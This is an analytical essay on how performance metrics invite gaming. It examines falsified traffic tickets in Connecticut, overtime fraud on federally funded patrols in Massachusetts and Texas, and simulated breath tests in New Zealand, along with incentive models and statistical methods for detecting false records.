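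Departments just below the line therefore have the strongest reason to act, and those above it can relax. Departments can also move work from one period to another. Gibbons gives the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at some cost to the company.

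A developer whose model scores 79 when a contract requires 80 is in a similar position. One more point could win the contract, whether it comes from better training or from picking the best of many submissions.

### When inventing a ticket pays

An officer who is short of tickets can also make some up. If she thinks only about money, a false entry pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

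The gain includes the effort she saves and anything the ticket earns her. Suppose the gain is $20, and getting caught would cost her $10,000 in lost pay. She comes out ahead on average if the chance that an entry exposes her is below 1 in 500.

Most officers would presumably not falsify a record even if they were unlikely to be caught, so the condition is more useful for identifying vulnerable records than for predicting who will cheat. Warnings are easier to invent than tickets because they usually leave no court file, but a court file makes detection more likely only if somebody compares it with the officer's log.

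A fixed penalty is also worse at deterring someone who has already started. Suppose each false entry has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being exposed. A single entry gains her $20 but has an expected loss of $50, so it isn't worth the risk. With 500 entries, she gains $10,000 and the expected loss is only about $9,200, because the department can sack her only once. Larger penalties for larger frauds would change this, as would checking for patterns across many entries.

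Teachers have faced the same temptation. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. They point out that when people can waste effort on manipulating a measure, whoever sets the reward should tie less of it to that measure, much as they would if the measure were noisy.

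### The case for counting

Without a ticket count, an officer could spend a four-hour overtime shift parked behind a warehouse. Her supervisor might never find out, and the town's death figures would almost certainly not reveal it. Ticket counts are available promptly, and the department knows who wrote each ticket. In the worked example, a modest payment for a badly flawed count is still better than no payment.

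The usual alternative is to pay for the outcome, as Davies suggests. A bonus tied to road deaths would give the officer no reason to bother with broken tail lights. But a bad crash on someone else's shift could cost her the bonus, and if she dislikes risk, the funder has to pay her more to accept that risk. Suppose, in the same example, that the funder replaces the ticket count with a measure that reflects only her work at dangerous sites plus random noise. If r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise, the best possible surplus is 8/(1 + rσ²), which is the full 8 when there is no noise. Once rσ² is above 4, the surplus falls below the 1.6 from a noise-free ticket count, even though the ticket count wastes four-fifths of the potential gain. In a city like Bay St. Louis, which can go a whole year without a speeding death, rσ² is probably well above 4.

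This argument is weaker for a large AI developer. Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less between firms than for individuals, and a company with many customers can absorb an unlucky result more easily than an officer who would lose a month's overtime pay. A funder could therefore tie some of a developer's money to noisier evidence of whether its model is useful, and would have less reason to rely on a convenient score.

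Some paid counts work well. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a car windshield installation company that switched from salaries to payment per windshield. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the job now attracted workers who did well under the new system. But Gibbons doubts that many jobs are as narrow and easy to check as fitting a windshield.

Funders can also make a count harder to game by hiding how they will use it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which parts of a subject an exam would cover, so that they would study all of it. In their model, an agent who knows which of two tasks is easier for him concentrates on it. If the principal waits until the work is done and then chooses at random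 which task will earn more, a cautious agent protects himself by spreading his effort across both. He also wants higher pay in return for the risk. Random choice does not work on an agent who hardly minds risk, so it may do less to restrain a rich company than an individual officer.

Together, these models support paying by count when each unit is worth about the same to the funder, little unmeasured work competes for the same hours, the records are easy to check, and the outcome is too noisy to pay for. An overtime speed patrol meets the second and fourth conditions well. It meets the first poorly unless the funder also controls where officers patrol, and the third depends on someone checking the records.

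### Four predictions

If the theory is right, police records should show the following patterns wherever money or careers depend on the count.

1. Officers will shift towards the tickets that take least effort. Minor faults will make up more of the total, and speeding tickets will cluster where speeders are easy to catch, even if crashes happen elsewhere.
2. Totals will bunch just above a minimum. Officers or departments slightly short of it will speed up near the deadline, and those who have reached it will slow down.
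3. Work that nobody counts will get worse or take longer, especially if the same officers do it during the same hours. The ticket data alone will not show this.
4. People will invent entries where a false record takes little effort and nobody compares it with a record kept by someone else. Invented entries should be more common in officers' own logs than in court files. Among AI developers, invented scores should be rare when outsiders can get hold of both the model and the test, since they can run the test again.

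## Falsified ticket records in Connecticut and on federally paid overtime

In 2018 the Connecticut State Police found that four troopers at a barracks in the east of the state had entered hundreds of tickets for traffic stops that never happened. According to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*, they wanted to win favour with their supervisors. The tickets existed only in the police computer system, so presumably no driver had to pay one.

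The state police suspended one trooper for ten days and another for two, according to Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024). By February 2024, three of the four troopers had retired and the fourth was still on the job. The public learned of the internal investigation only when reporters at Hearst Connecticut Media uncovered it in 2022. The state can no longer charge the four because the statute of limitations has expired. News stories at first applied that limit to a different group of officers, an error that the Associated Press' *Correction* (2024) fixed. The troopers' treatment would have done little to deter other officers from inventing tickets.

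Connecticut has banned ticket quotas since 1991. But the same body of law lets commanders use a trooper's ticket count in evaluations, as the Connecticut news site Inside Investigator points out. Although nobody could lawfully order the four troopers to write a particular number of tickets, the troopers could still expect a higher count to help their evaluations.

### Matching two sets of records

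After the Hearst story, the obvious worry was that other troopers had done the same. Connecticut could check because a state law, named after the legislator Alvin Penn, requires police to report details of their traffic stops, including the driver's race, so that analysts can look for racial profiling. Ken Barone manages the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which collects this data. He and the economist Matthew Ross audited the state police's entries for 2014 to 2021 and published the results in June 2023.

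A genuine ticket should leave a trace in two places. The trooper records the stop in the police system, which supplies the racial profiling database. The ticket itself goes to the Central Infractions Bureau, the office that processes fines for minor offences. The audit compared the two in roughly this way:

1. The auditors took the stops that troopers had reported to the profiling database as ending in a ticket.
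2. They looked in the bureau's records for a ticket that fitted each stop.
3. If the profiling database had an entry and the bureau had no ticket, they called the entry overreported. If the bureau had a ticket and the profiling database had no entry, they called it underreported.
4. They counted the discrepancies for each trooper and picked out the troopers who had unusually many.

Suppose a trooper reports ten tickets for one day. The bureau has eight tickets from her for that day, and seven of them match her entries. She has therefore overreported three tickets and underreported one. Comparing only the daily totals would show a difference of two, even though four records disagree.

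The auditors reviewed more than 800,000 infractions submitted by 1,301 troopers, according to the news site CT Mirror. They could not corroborate 25,966 of the entries in the profiling database, about 3% of the records they reviewed, or an average of 20 per trooper over eight years. They thought the number of false records could be as high as about 58,500, or 7%. They also identified 130 troopers with unusually many discrepancies.

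One of the lead authors told lawmakers that the overreported tickets were almost 10% more likely to list a white driver, while the underreported ones were more likely to involve minority drivers, News 12 Connecticut reported. Both errors inflated the share of white drivers in the records, so any test for racial profiling that used the database would have relied on distorted figures, whatever the troopers had intended.

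Proving wrongdoing was outside the audit's scope. "It was never our job to determine intentionality," Barone said later, adding that the job was to determine whether the records were accurate. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2024), he said the unmatched records had a high likelihood of being "false or inaccurate", a phrase that covers anything from a typing error to a possible crime. Much of the news coverage dropped "inaccurate", and within weeks people in the state were discussing tens of thousands of fake tickets.

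Barone's team gave the state police a full copy of the audit in April 2023, two months before it came out, and offered to print a written response. The police declined. They may have missed a chance to explain, before the number became widely known, some innocent reasons why a record might have no match.

### What the Daly inquiry found

Governor Ned Lamont hired Deirdre Daly, a former chief federal prosecutor for Connecticut, to find out what the troopers had intended. Her team at the law firm Finn Dixon & Herling reported in February 2024 that most of the discrepancies were errors and that intentional falsification was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested, according to CT Mirror.

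Craven (2024), in *'Witch hunt.' Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*, lists the causes Daly identified. Troopers had entered data carelessly or without proper training, dispatchers had misunderstood troopers, and there were technical faults. Some stops concerned non-moving violations, and others had produced "town tickets", which never reach the Central Infractions Bureau's database, so a genuine ticket could have no match there.

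Paper tickets were another possible cause. Before Daly finished, the president of the troopers' union told reporters that the state police had already cleared 27 of the 130 flagged troopers. He said investigators had gone through the files and found 177 handwritten tickets for one trooper and 70 for another, according to News 12 Connecticut. The union was not a neutral source, but other people can check paper tickets.

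Daly concluded that six troopers still on active duty and one constable "may have falsified traffic stop data". One of the troopers apparently "entered verbal warnings as infractions to appear more productive to his supervisors". Those stops and drivers were real, and only the tickets were false. The entries would have been harder to spot than invented stops, since a dispatcher's record or a camera would confirm that the trooper had pulled somebody over.

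Daly found no evidence that anyone had set out to skew the racial data. Some months earlier, the union had suggested that some troopers might have inflated their stops to meet quotas. Quotas are illegal in Connecticut, but this explanation fits both the 2018 case and Daly's one clear example.

The count of seven probably includes only the officers against whom specific evidence survived, so more may have invented tickets. Daly's investigators had to reconstruct stops that were up to nine years old, and a trooper who had invented a ticket in 2015 could plausibly blame a computer. But nothing Daly found supports a figure anywhere near 130.

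Barone said that Daly's report had confirmed his findings, and Lamont said that it had vindicated the state police. Both had a case, since the records were as unreliable as Barone had said but most of the troopers were honest. Daly criticized the leadership much more than the troopers. According to Connecticut Public, she blamed senior officers for allowing "deficient data-entry practices to develop and persist", and thought that an effective and open response to the 2018 misconduct could have significantly improved compliance with the racial profiling law. Sloppy records also protect dishonest officers, because an invented ticket is hard to notice among thousands of mistakes.

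### How the criminal inquiries ended

Federal prosecutors had opened their own case. In October 2023 a grand jury subpoena required the state police to hand over ticket data going back to 2014. The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which normally investigates corrupt officials, led the inquiry.

On August 1, 2024, Lamont and Ronnell Higgins, the commissioner in charge of the state police, announced that federal officials had dropped the case without charging anyone. CT Mirror reported that federal officials had told the state about the decision but had not put it in a letter, and Higgins said nobody had told him the reason. Lamont took the closure as proof that there had been no collective effort to falsify tickets. That may well be true, but the closure is weak evidence for it, because prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt and can drop a case when old records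 make that impossible. At the press conference, Lamont also said that "perhaps six or seven troopers" had been falsifying, which went further than Daly's "may have".

Discipline has been slower. By June 2024 the state police had been investigating 16 officers, according to Connecticut DESPP's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024). Daly had referred seven of them, and an internal review had added seven more troopers and two constables. In August Higgins said he expected to share more within weeks about the seven officers Daly referred. Those seven had been on administrative leave since about February, and he would not rule out criminal charges. The state police do not appear to have published the result.

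There is also no public sign that Connecticut has repaid any federal money. The U.S. Department of Transportation was investigating separately in early 2024 but does not seem to have announced a finding. The clearest consequences so far were for state police leaders. James Rovella, then the commissioner, and Stavros Mellekas, the colonel who ran the state police, both stepped down within months of the audit.

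### The 131 grant-paid shifts

The Department of Transportation was interested because it had paid for some of the patrols that produced the flagged tickets. Hearst obtained records showing that troopers had logged hundreds of these tickets on federally funded overtime. Ingram reports in *CT troopers issued questionable tickets during federally funded shifts, records show* that 131 of these shifts included a flagged ticket. The state police had spent more than $6 million in federal funds since 2014, and the state or individual troopers might have to repay money if investigators found misuse.

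The $6 million is the total the state police spent, including every shift on which nothing went wrong, so only part of it is suspect. If each of the 131 shifts cost $1,000, which is probably too high, they would come to $131,000, or about 2% of the total. Each of those shifts had a flagged ticket, but they were identified before Daly found that most discrepancies were errors. They therefore include any shift on which a trooper patrolled the full time and mistyped one entry.

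The figures also provide little evidence about whether the grants caused troopers to invent tickets. "Hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, which is less than 4% of the 25,966 unmatched records. Nearly all the discrepancies therefore arose on shifts the federal government did not pay for, so the grants cannot have directly caused them.

The grants could still have increased falsification on the shifts they paid for. Testing this requires knowing what share of all tickets came from those shifts. Suppose 3% of the flagged tickets did. If grant-paid shifts produced only 1% of all tickets, their tickets were about three times as likely as average to be flagged, which would be a reason to suspect the grants. If they produced 6% of all tickets, their tickets were half as likely as average to be flagged. The published account of the Hearst records does not give this share. Even a higher rate would not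 show that the grants caused falsification, because troopers who volunteer for overtime may differ from those who don't, and officers working outside their usual area may make more mistakes.

The troopers whose motives are known, the four in 2018 and the one who turned warnings into tickets, wanted to impress their supervisors. Connecticut commanders could use ticket counts in evaluations whether or not a federal grant required them. A trooper on a grant-paid shift was under the same pressure as on any other day and also earned overtime pay.

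The federal count offered no protection, though. Connecticut's annual report for fiscal year 2022, which NHTSA publishes, lists the "Activity Measures" achieved on grant-funded overtime. If the state compiled its earlier totals from officers' logs in the same way, then any invented ticket on a grant-paid shift went into the figure NHTSA received, and NHTSA had no way to detect it there. The racial profiling project found the discrepancies because it had a separate reason to examine individual stops.

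### Fraud on traffic overtime elsewhere

Stronger evidence about federally paid patrols comes from Massachusetts and Texas. In Massachusetts, officers mostly claimed pay for hours they had not worked. Lieutenant Daniel Griffin ran the state police's traffic safety programme, which used federal grants for sobriety checkpoints and the "Click It or Ticket" seat belt campaign. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from 2015 to 2018 he, Sergeant William Robertson and other troopers in his section regularly arrived late for grant-paid overtime shifts and left early, but claimed the full hours. In December 2023 a jury convicted Griffin and Robertson of conspiracy, theft concerning a federal programme and wire fraud.

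A judge sentenced Griffin to five years in prison and Robertson to three. Griffin also had to pay $329,163 in restitution and a $176,700 fine, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. The restitution is not a reliable measure of the stolen overtime, because he had also pleaded guilty to other counts of wire fraud and to filing false tax returns. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2025 but told the lower court to recalculate part of what Griffin had to forfeit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fraud Convictions Upheld for Massachusetts State Police Officers* (2025).

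Prosecutors quoted in Universal Hub's *State Police lieutenant gets five years for role in overtime scandal* wrote that NHTSA thought more grant money would mean "more officers on the road, and more hours of traffic safety enforcement". Because the grant paid for hours, the troopers claimed hours they hadn't worked and submitted false paperwork to cover them. A supervisor's signature was little protection, since the man in charge of the programme was claiming false hours himself.

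A Dallas officer named Rushing also wrote false tickets, and pleaded guilty to doing so on overtime that NHTSA paid for through a Texas programme called STEP, the Selective Traffic Enforcement Program. The programme paid him for 41 four-hour shifts. He sometimes cited drivers for violations that had not happened, after they had driven away. He looked up their details in police databases and forged a driver's signature, according to FreightWaves' *Ex-Dallas police officer pleads guilty to fraudulent ticket-writing scheme*. NHTSA sent the money through the Texas Department of Transportation, which gave the city more than $890,000 for the patrols.

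Rushing was not paid per ticket, but a four-hour shift with no tickets might have led someone to ask what he had been doing. When a grant pays by the hour and tickets serve as proof of work, a dishonest officer has a reason to invent them even if the grant sets no ticket target.

Investigators suspected similar schemes in two other Texas cities, though the following accounts come from indictments and are only allegations. *Former El Paso Police Officer Indicted in Local Court* (2012), from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, describes an officer accused of giving false hours and false ticket numbers when he claimed STEP overtime. He was one of 25 El Paso officers under suspicion. The inspector general's *Former Fort Worth Police Officer Indicted in Local Court* (2011) describes a case in which nine officers came under suspicion. They allegedly wrote genuine tickets during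 their normal working day but recorded false times so that the tickets looked like overtime work. One officer allegedly received more than $20,000 this way for hours he had not worked.

Five former El Paso officers went to court claiming that the department had an illegal ticket quota, and the city denied it, according to *Two Former El Paso Officers Indicted*. At least one of the five had resigned after the inquiry into the grant money began. Officers under suspicion have a reason to blame a quota, and a quota would not explain why anyone claimed false hours.

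State auditors also examined Dallas County, where sheriff's deputies had earned overtime from $886,860 in STEP money between 2009 and 2011. The Texas Department of Transportation's audit concluded that a sizable part of the money had been misspent, according to a Voice Media Group story. Prosecutors charged three former deputies and declined to charge three others.

In Houston's well-known ticket scandal, the overtime came from court appearances. Click2Houston's *Former HPD officers indicted in ticket scandal* (2015) reported that a grand jury indicted three former officers in January 2015 for allegedly naming one another as witnesses on traffic tickets when they had not been there. An officer named as a witness could be called to testify and earn overtime for it. None of the reports mentions a federal grant.

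| Police force | False record | Who paid for the overtime | How far the case got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police | Hours not worked | Federal traffic safety grants | Two convictions, upheld on appeal |
| Dallas police | Invented violations, to support overtime shifts | NHTSA, through Texas | Guilty plea |
| Dallas County deputies | Misuse of overtime money | The same Texas programme, so probably federal | State audit and criminal charges |
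| El Paso police | Hours and ticket numbers | NHTSA, through Texas | Indictment; 25 officers suspected |
| Fort Worth police | Overtime hours on genuine regular-duty tickets | NHTSA, through Texas | Indictment; nine officers suspected |
| Houston police | Absent colleagues named as witnesses | Court overtime, with no federal grant mentioned | Three officers indicted |

These cases prove that officers have defrauded the federal traffic grants, but they don't show how common the fraud is, since they include only fraud that was discovered. In all but the Houston case, the officers were after hourly pay from the grant, so an auditor who checked only whether the tickets were real would have missed most of the fraud in Massachusetts and Fort Worth.

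### What a missing match can prove

The chance that an unmatched record is a fake depends heavily on how often honest records fail to match. Let f be the share of all records that officers invented, and e the share of genuine records that go unmatched through error. If invented records never find a match, then the share of unmatched records that are fake is

f / (f + (1 − f)e).

The figures below are only an illustration. If a dataset had 800,000 ticket records, about the number in Connecticut, and officers had invented one in every 1,000, it would contain 800 false records.

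| Genuine records that fail to match | Unmatched genuine records | Total unmatched | Share of unmatched that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 799 | 1,599 | 50% |
| 1% | 7,992 | 8,792 | 9% |
| 3% | 23,976 | 24,776 | 3% |

The last row gives a total close to the audit's 25,966 unmatched records, but only about one in 31 of the records in that total is invented. Officers could also have invented nearly all 25,966, if honest records almost never failed to match. The number of invented records cannot be determined from the total alone.

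The underreported tickets offer a little evidence about whether the overreported ones were deliberate. A trooper who wants to look productive gains nothing by leaving a real ticket out of the police system. If troopers often did so, careless data entry must have been common, and it probably produced many of the overreported tickets too. Someone hiding stops of minority drivers would also leave tickets out, but Daly found no evidence of that.

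Looking at individual troopers also helps, up to a point. Many of the mistakes in Connecticut were habits, so they would not be spread fairly evenly across troopers as random mistakes would. A trooper who usually wrote on paper, or who worked in a town whose tickets went elsewhere, could build up a long list of unmatched tickets without inventing any. A cluster suggests that the records share a cause and gives investigators a sensible place to start.

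The direct way to estimate e is to draw a random sample of the unmatched records and search for each ticket by hand. A few hundred records would have been enough for a rough estimate, which the audit could have published alongside its headline number. The 247 handwritten tickets that the union president described also offer some evidence about e, but they aren't a substitute for a random sample because they came from just two troopers, both already singled out by the audit.

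Reporters at the Houston television station KHOU found stronger evidence by comparing tickets with one another. They repeatedly came across pairs with exactly the same date and time, in which an officer wrote one ticket and was named as a witness on the other, miles away. IRE (2014), an association of investigative journalists, describes the method. A missing ticket may only have been mislaid, but an officer can't be in two places at once, so at least one ticket in each pair must be wrong. One such pair could result from a mistake in recording the time, but a long series involving the same few officers is much harder to explain as honest error.

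Matching tickets to court records does not catch every false claim. The Fort Worth tickets were genuine, so they would have matched any court's records, and only a comparison with the officers' duty rosters could show that they were written during regular shifts. In Dallas, Rushing used real people's details. If his citations reached the court, they would have passed a check like Connecticut's and come to light only if a driver objected.

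Connecticut has since made electronic tickets compulsory and added ticket numbers to the police system for all infractions. With a shared number, an analyst can look up the exact ticket instead of judging whether two entries seem to describe the same stop, which should remove many false alarms. But if a single entry fills both databases, the records will match even when the ticket is invented. The check is useful only if someone other than the trooper adds to the second record, for example when a driver pays or contests the fine.

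None of this covers stops that end without a ticket. Inside Investigator reported in August 2026 that a Connecticut sergeant had been texting his team of about eleven troopers on weekend mornings to aim for at least 18 traffic stops that day. That is fewer than two each, and because he asked for stops rather than tickets, it may not count as a quota under the state's definition. Of troopers' 43,201 stops so far that year, 57% had ended in a written or verbal warning. The Central Infractions Bureau has no record of warnings, so if a trooper invented one, a repeat of the 2023 audit would not detect it. Checking these stops requires a separate record, such as the dispatcher's log or the patrol car's video. For breath tests, that record is the testing device's data, which New Zealand's police later searched with an algorithm.

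## Falsified breath tests under funding agreements in New Zealand, Australia and Ireland

New Zealand police officers test drivers for alcohol with a hand-held device that stores the time and GPS position of every test. In August 2025, police analysts mapped the tests and noticed that one officer had recorded 11 in five minutes along 3.5 kilometres of road, an average speed of about 42 km/h. The officer had logged no traffic stop or checkpoint at the time, according to police documents described in *How police discovered 30,000 'falsely or erroneously' recorded breath tests* (2025), by the country's public radio broadcaster, RNZ.

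The analysts later found about 31,000 suspect tests. The American highway safety grants pay for hours on patrol, but part of the New Zealand police's funding depended on the number of breath tests.

### What New Zealand pays its police to count

The New Zealand Transport Agency (NZTA) pays for road policing from a national transport fund. Its *Road Policing Investment Programme 2024–2027* (2024) describes a three-year agreement worth NZ$1.335 billion. At least 1,070 officers spend 90% or more of their time on road policing, and the rest of the force contributes during its ordinary duties.

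In return, police must carry out at least 3.3 million breath tests a year, 65% of them at the times when serious drink-driving crashes are most common. NZTA set this level as a minimum because "any activity delivered above this makes our roads even safer". The programme has no required level for drunk drivers caught, or for deaths and injuries. NZTA only tracks whether deaths and injuries rise or fall, because fuel prices and many other things affect them.

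Police receive most of the money whether or not they meet their targets. The remaining $24 million a year, about 5.5% of the core funding, depends on their meeting all the minimums for speed and impairment. NZTA checks progress every quarter and releases $6 million if police are on track, according to RNZ's *Transport Agency halts $6m in funding to police until breath test targets* (2025). If police miss a quarter, they can still earn the money by catching up before the financial year ends in June. Any money they haven't earned by then goes back to the transport fund.

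The government announced the programme in August 2024. In RNZ's *AA backs breath-testing boost* (2024), Simon Douglas of the Automobile Association called the conditional payment "a brand new idea" and wanted somebody to watch for unintended effects. Simeon Brown, then the transport minister, said the payment would keep police testing drivers at a consistent rate. The money would pay for more policing, not staff bonuses.

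Police breath testing had recovered before any funding depended on the number of tests. Testing fell from around 3 million a year to under 1.3 million before the previous government introduced targets in 2019, and it began to climb steeply in mid-2022, according to Greater Auckland's *road policing performance* (2025), a transport blog's analysis of police data. In 2023/24 police carried out 3.58 million tests (NZTA, 2024), 280,000 more than the new minimum would require.

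In the programme's first year, police met every minimum except the one for seat belts, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Road Safety Objectives* (2025).

| Activity | Minimum for 2024/25 | Police result | Conditional money at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath tests | 3,300,000 | 4.2 million | Yes |
| Breath tests at high-risk times | 2,145,000 | 2,177,179 in the first nine months | Yes |
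| Speeding offences issued by officers | 430,000 | 518,905 | Yes |
| Mobile phone offences | 40,000 | Over 55,000 | No |
| Seat belt and child restraint offences | 60,000 | About 46,000 | No |

Police fell short of the minimum for seat belt offences but easily beat the one for phone offences, although neither earned them conditional money. Effort substitution could explain the seat belt shortfall, but it would not explain why police did so well on phone offences. The ministry took the shortage of seat belt tickets as a sign that most people were buckling up. NZTA's *NZ Transport Agency Waka Kotahi annual report 2025* (2025) gives this some support, since 258 unrestrained people died or were seriously injured, well under the agency's limit of 320.

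The annual report recorded 387 deaths and serious injuries involving alcohol, against NZTA's target of fewer than 300. Ministers had earlier credited breath tests with cutting alcohol-related deaths from 92 in 2023 to 57 in 2024. These figures could both be right, because NZTA's includes serious injuries and covers a different 12 months. Greater Auckland also noticed that police did not catch many more drunk drivers as the number of tests rose. Frequent tests may have deterred people from drinking before they drove, or officers may have added tests where few drivers had been drinking, and these explanations cannot be distinguished by counting tests.

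### How the algorithm worked

Before using the device, an officer enters a six-digit ID number, which the device cannot verify. She then selects a passive test, the quick check that most drivers get at a checkpoint. After each test, the device needs up to 15 seconds to reset. It cannot detect whether a driver was there, so it records a test the same way when an officer runs it alone in her car.

New Zealand Police's *Proactive Release of Breath Screening Test issue information* (2026) describes the rule that analysts wrote to find irregular tests. They took consecutive tests from the same device that were no more than 90 seconds apart, and divided the distance between them by the time. They flagged the tests if the result was more than 20 km/h, so two tests a minute apart would be flagged if they were more than 333 metres apart.

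The rule is hard to trigger by accident, because an officer who is testing drivers has to stay more or less in one place. It misses officers who invent tests while parked, or who drive along but wait two minutes between clicks.

The first search covered July 1, 2024 to August 17, 2025 and found 26,599 irregular tests. Extending it to the end of September added 4,362, for a total of 30,961, or 0.58% of 5.3 million tests. The extra six weeks averaged about 100 irregular tests a day, up from 64. Steve Greally, the director of road policing, had written to a superior about the problem on August 18, at the start of those six weeks, but he did not tell the country's road policing managers that the practice "must stop immediately" until October 9.

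About 120 staff came under investigation, a number that later rose to 130. They worked in every police district, and 82% of the ID numbers belonged to staff in dedicated road policing jobs. Some tests were recorded under the ID numbers of off-duty officers, which suggests that colleagues had used the devices without changing the login.

The police analysts thought it "almost certain" that most of the tests were not legitimate. They accepted that training, a mistake or real work might explain the tests of an officer who had fewer than ten. This is much stronger evidence of falsification than Connecticut's unmatched tickets, many of which had innocent causes.

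### What happened to the money

On September 11 the police minister's office asked police not to contact partner agencies until ministers had been briefed. NZTA learned of the falsified tests on September 22, through the transport minister's office, and complained of a "clear breach" of an agreement that police would give it no surprises.

By early December, NZTA had paused its decision on the $6 million for July to September 2025. It later held back a second quarter's money, bringing the total to $12 million. Police continued to receive the other $103 million or so each quarter. They admitted they could not detect any tests that officers might have invented while parked, so NZTA commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy WSP.

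After months of work, NZTA had a final report in April 2026 and had shared it with its partner agencies. The transport minister, Chris Bishop, had not received it and said he was unhappy with the delay (Sherwood, 2026, *Bishop 'unhappy' investigation into police breath testing taking so long*). The published report gave WSP's initial figure of up to 111,000 anomalous tests, about 2% of the total, and its final count of 42,678, or 0.8% (Sherwood, *More 'irregular' police breath tests than first thought, data shows*).

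The difference came mainly from a dispute about roadside checkpoints. In one of its two methods, WSP looked for clusters of tests that followed each other faster than an officer could test real drivers. Police objected that an efficient checkpoint can take less than 20 seconds per driver, and WSP removed the method from its final count.

Police had a reasonable point. A device that resets in 15 seconds allows 240 tests an hour, and a checkpoint that takes 20 seconds per driver completes 180. These rates are so close that speed alone is weak evidence that no driver was tested. But removing the method also removed any invented tests it had correctly caught. WSP could have sampled the fast clusters and looked for a logged checkpoint at the same time and place, much as police did with the first officer.

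Another possible check is whether an officer's tests ever find a driver over the limit, since an officer who fakes tests by clicking the device alone and sober will never find one. Over one weekend in November 2026, police in Wellington carried out 3,254 passive tests and found 13 drivers over the limit, or 0.4%, according to New Zealand Police's *Wellington Police upscale roadside testing over the weekend* (2026). At that rate, the chance of 1,000 genuine tests in a row finding none is about 2%. The rate varies with the hour and the road, so an analyst would have to compare each officer with others at similar checkpoints.

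The final count is also partly an estimate. Greally said the roughly 12,000 tests added to the original 30,961 were the "likely number" invented by stationary officers, based on a statistical method that police, NZTA and the reviewer had agreed on. Police will not try to identify the officers responsible. Sherwood's *Police say staff probe into additional irregular breath tests 'impractical'* reports that Greally called doing so impractical because it would mean investigating every officer and every checkpoint.

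NZTA did not need to know exactly how many tests were invented to decide about the money, because police would have met the target even if all 111,000 anomalous tests had been. With the irregular tests removed, police had carried out 3,178,981 tests between July 2025 and March 2026, 28% more than the 2,475,000 required. NZTA authorised $18 million, the full conditional amount for those three quarters.

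The pause therefore delayed the police's funding but did not reduce it. Most of the false tests date from 2024/25, but the paused funding was for 2025/26, and NZTA does not appear to have reclaimed any money for 2024/25.

Police say they still run the algorithm and leave the tests it flags out of their reports. They also say the minimum rises to 3.5 million for the programme's third year, which began in July 2026, although the original agreement set it at 3.3 million for all three years.

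### Was there "no pressure" to invent tests?

Jill Rogers, then an acting deputy police commissioner, argued that there had been "no pressure" because police had legitimately beaten the national target by about 900,000 tests. She added that individual officers had no specific breath-test targets, according to RNZ's *'There was no pressure'* (2025). Police ruled out reviewing the target.

This is convincing as a statement about the organisation. The false tests were less than 1% of the total, and police would have earned the conditional money without them. Officers received no bonus from it, so it is unlikely that many of them clicked a device in a moving car to protect NZTA's $6 million a quarter.

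But an officer can still look slow to her supervisor when the national target is exceeded, and a large surplus can make it harder for her to match her colleagues. If the 1,070 dedicated road policing officers had done all the tests themselves in 2024/25, they would have needed about 3,080 each to reach the national minimum, and would have averaged about 3,930. An officer with 3,300 would have done more than her share of the target but could still have looked like the slowest member of her team. Other officers also carry out tests, so the real averages are lower, but the same reasoning applies.

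The internal police analysis concluded that some staff had "simulated" tests "to increase their statistics", which suggests that they cared about their own numbers. Local habits or supervision probably mattered too. Some work groups contained more than one of the officers under investigation, and three of the 12 districts, Waitematā, Wellington and Canterbury, accounted for two-thirds of the irregular tests. That is probably more than their share of genuine tests. The Auckland region, which consists of Waitematā and two other districts, did just over a quarter of the country's tests in 2024. Even if Waitematā had done all of those, Wellington and Canterbury would have needed to do about 40% of the national total between them for the three districts to reach two-thirds.

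Managers also praised high counts in public. In Scoop's *Tāmaki Makaurau Police Complete 1 Million Breath Tests In 2024* (2024), an Auckland road policing manager called a 41% rise in tests "staggering" and a credit to her teams. The Wellington release of November 2026, a year after the scandal, uses similar language. None of this proves that a supervisor gave any officer a target number of tests. The police's disciplinary guidelines listed pressuring a colleague to fake tests as an example of misconduct, but police have not said whether this happened.

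Rogers suggested a simpler motive. She said officers had clicked the device extra times at the start, middle or end of a shift, perhaps to make it look as if they had done work they had not. She also said she was "baffled", according to RNZ's *Over 100 police officers under investigation after breath tests falsified are still* (2025). Officers can want to look busy after a quiet hour even without a target. The quantities fit this explanation fairly well. The 30,961 tests average about 16 a month for each of the 130 people over 15 months, which looks more like padding than like inventing whole days of work. The average could hide a few extreme cases, though, and police have not published how the tests were distributed.

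Carelessness explains the least. It could account for officers with a handful of irregular tests and for some of the wrong ID numbers, but it is hard to see how anyone could carelessly record hundreds of breath tests while driving.

Idleness, or at least the wish to look busy, therefore seems the best explanation for most of the false tests, and comparison between colleagues seems to have made the problem worse in some places. The two causes are hard to separate because both depend on somebody looking at an officer's count. Publishing the reasons officers gave could help, but police have refused to do so to protect the people involved.

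The timing is ambiguous too. Irregular tests rose sharply from July to October 2024 and then declined until June 2025. We would expect officers chasing an annual minimum to speed up towards June, so the decline counts against the target as a direct cause. But the peak came in the first months of the new programme, when ministers and managers were talking about numbers. Police began the audit period on July 1, 2024 because the conditional funding started then. They have used the same device since 2015, so if the older location data survives, running the algorithm on the previous year's tests would show whether the practice was already common.

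Officers also risked little by inventing tests. Faking one took a few seconds, and until August 2025 almost nobody could have detected it, so even a trivial gain would have made it worthwhile. By November 2025 police had treated none of the cases as criminal and had stood nobody down for false tests alone, according to RNZ's *Breath test investigation* (2025). Even for serious misconduct, the most likely outcome was a formal warning.

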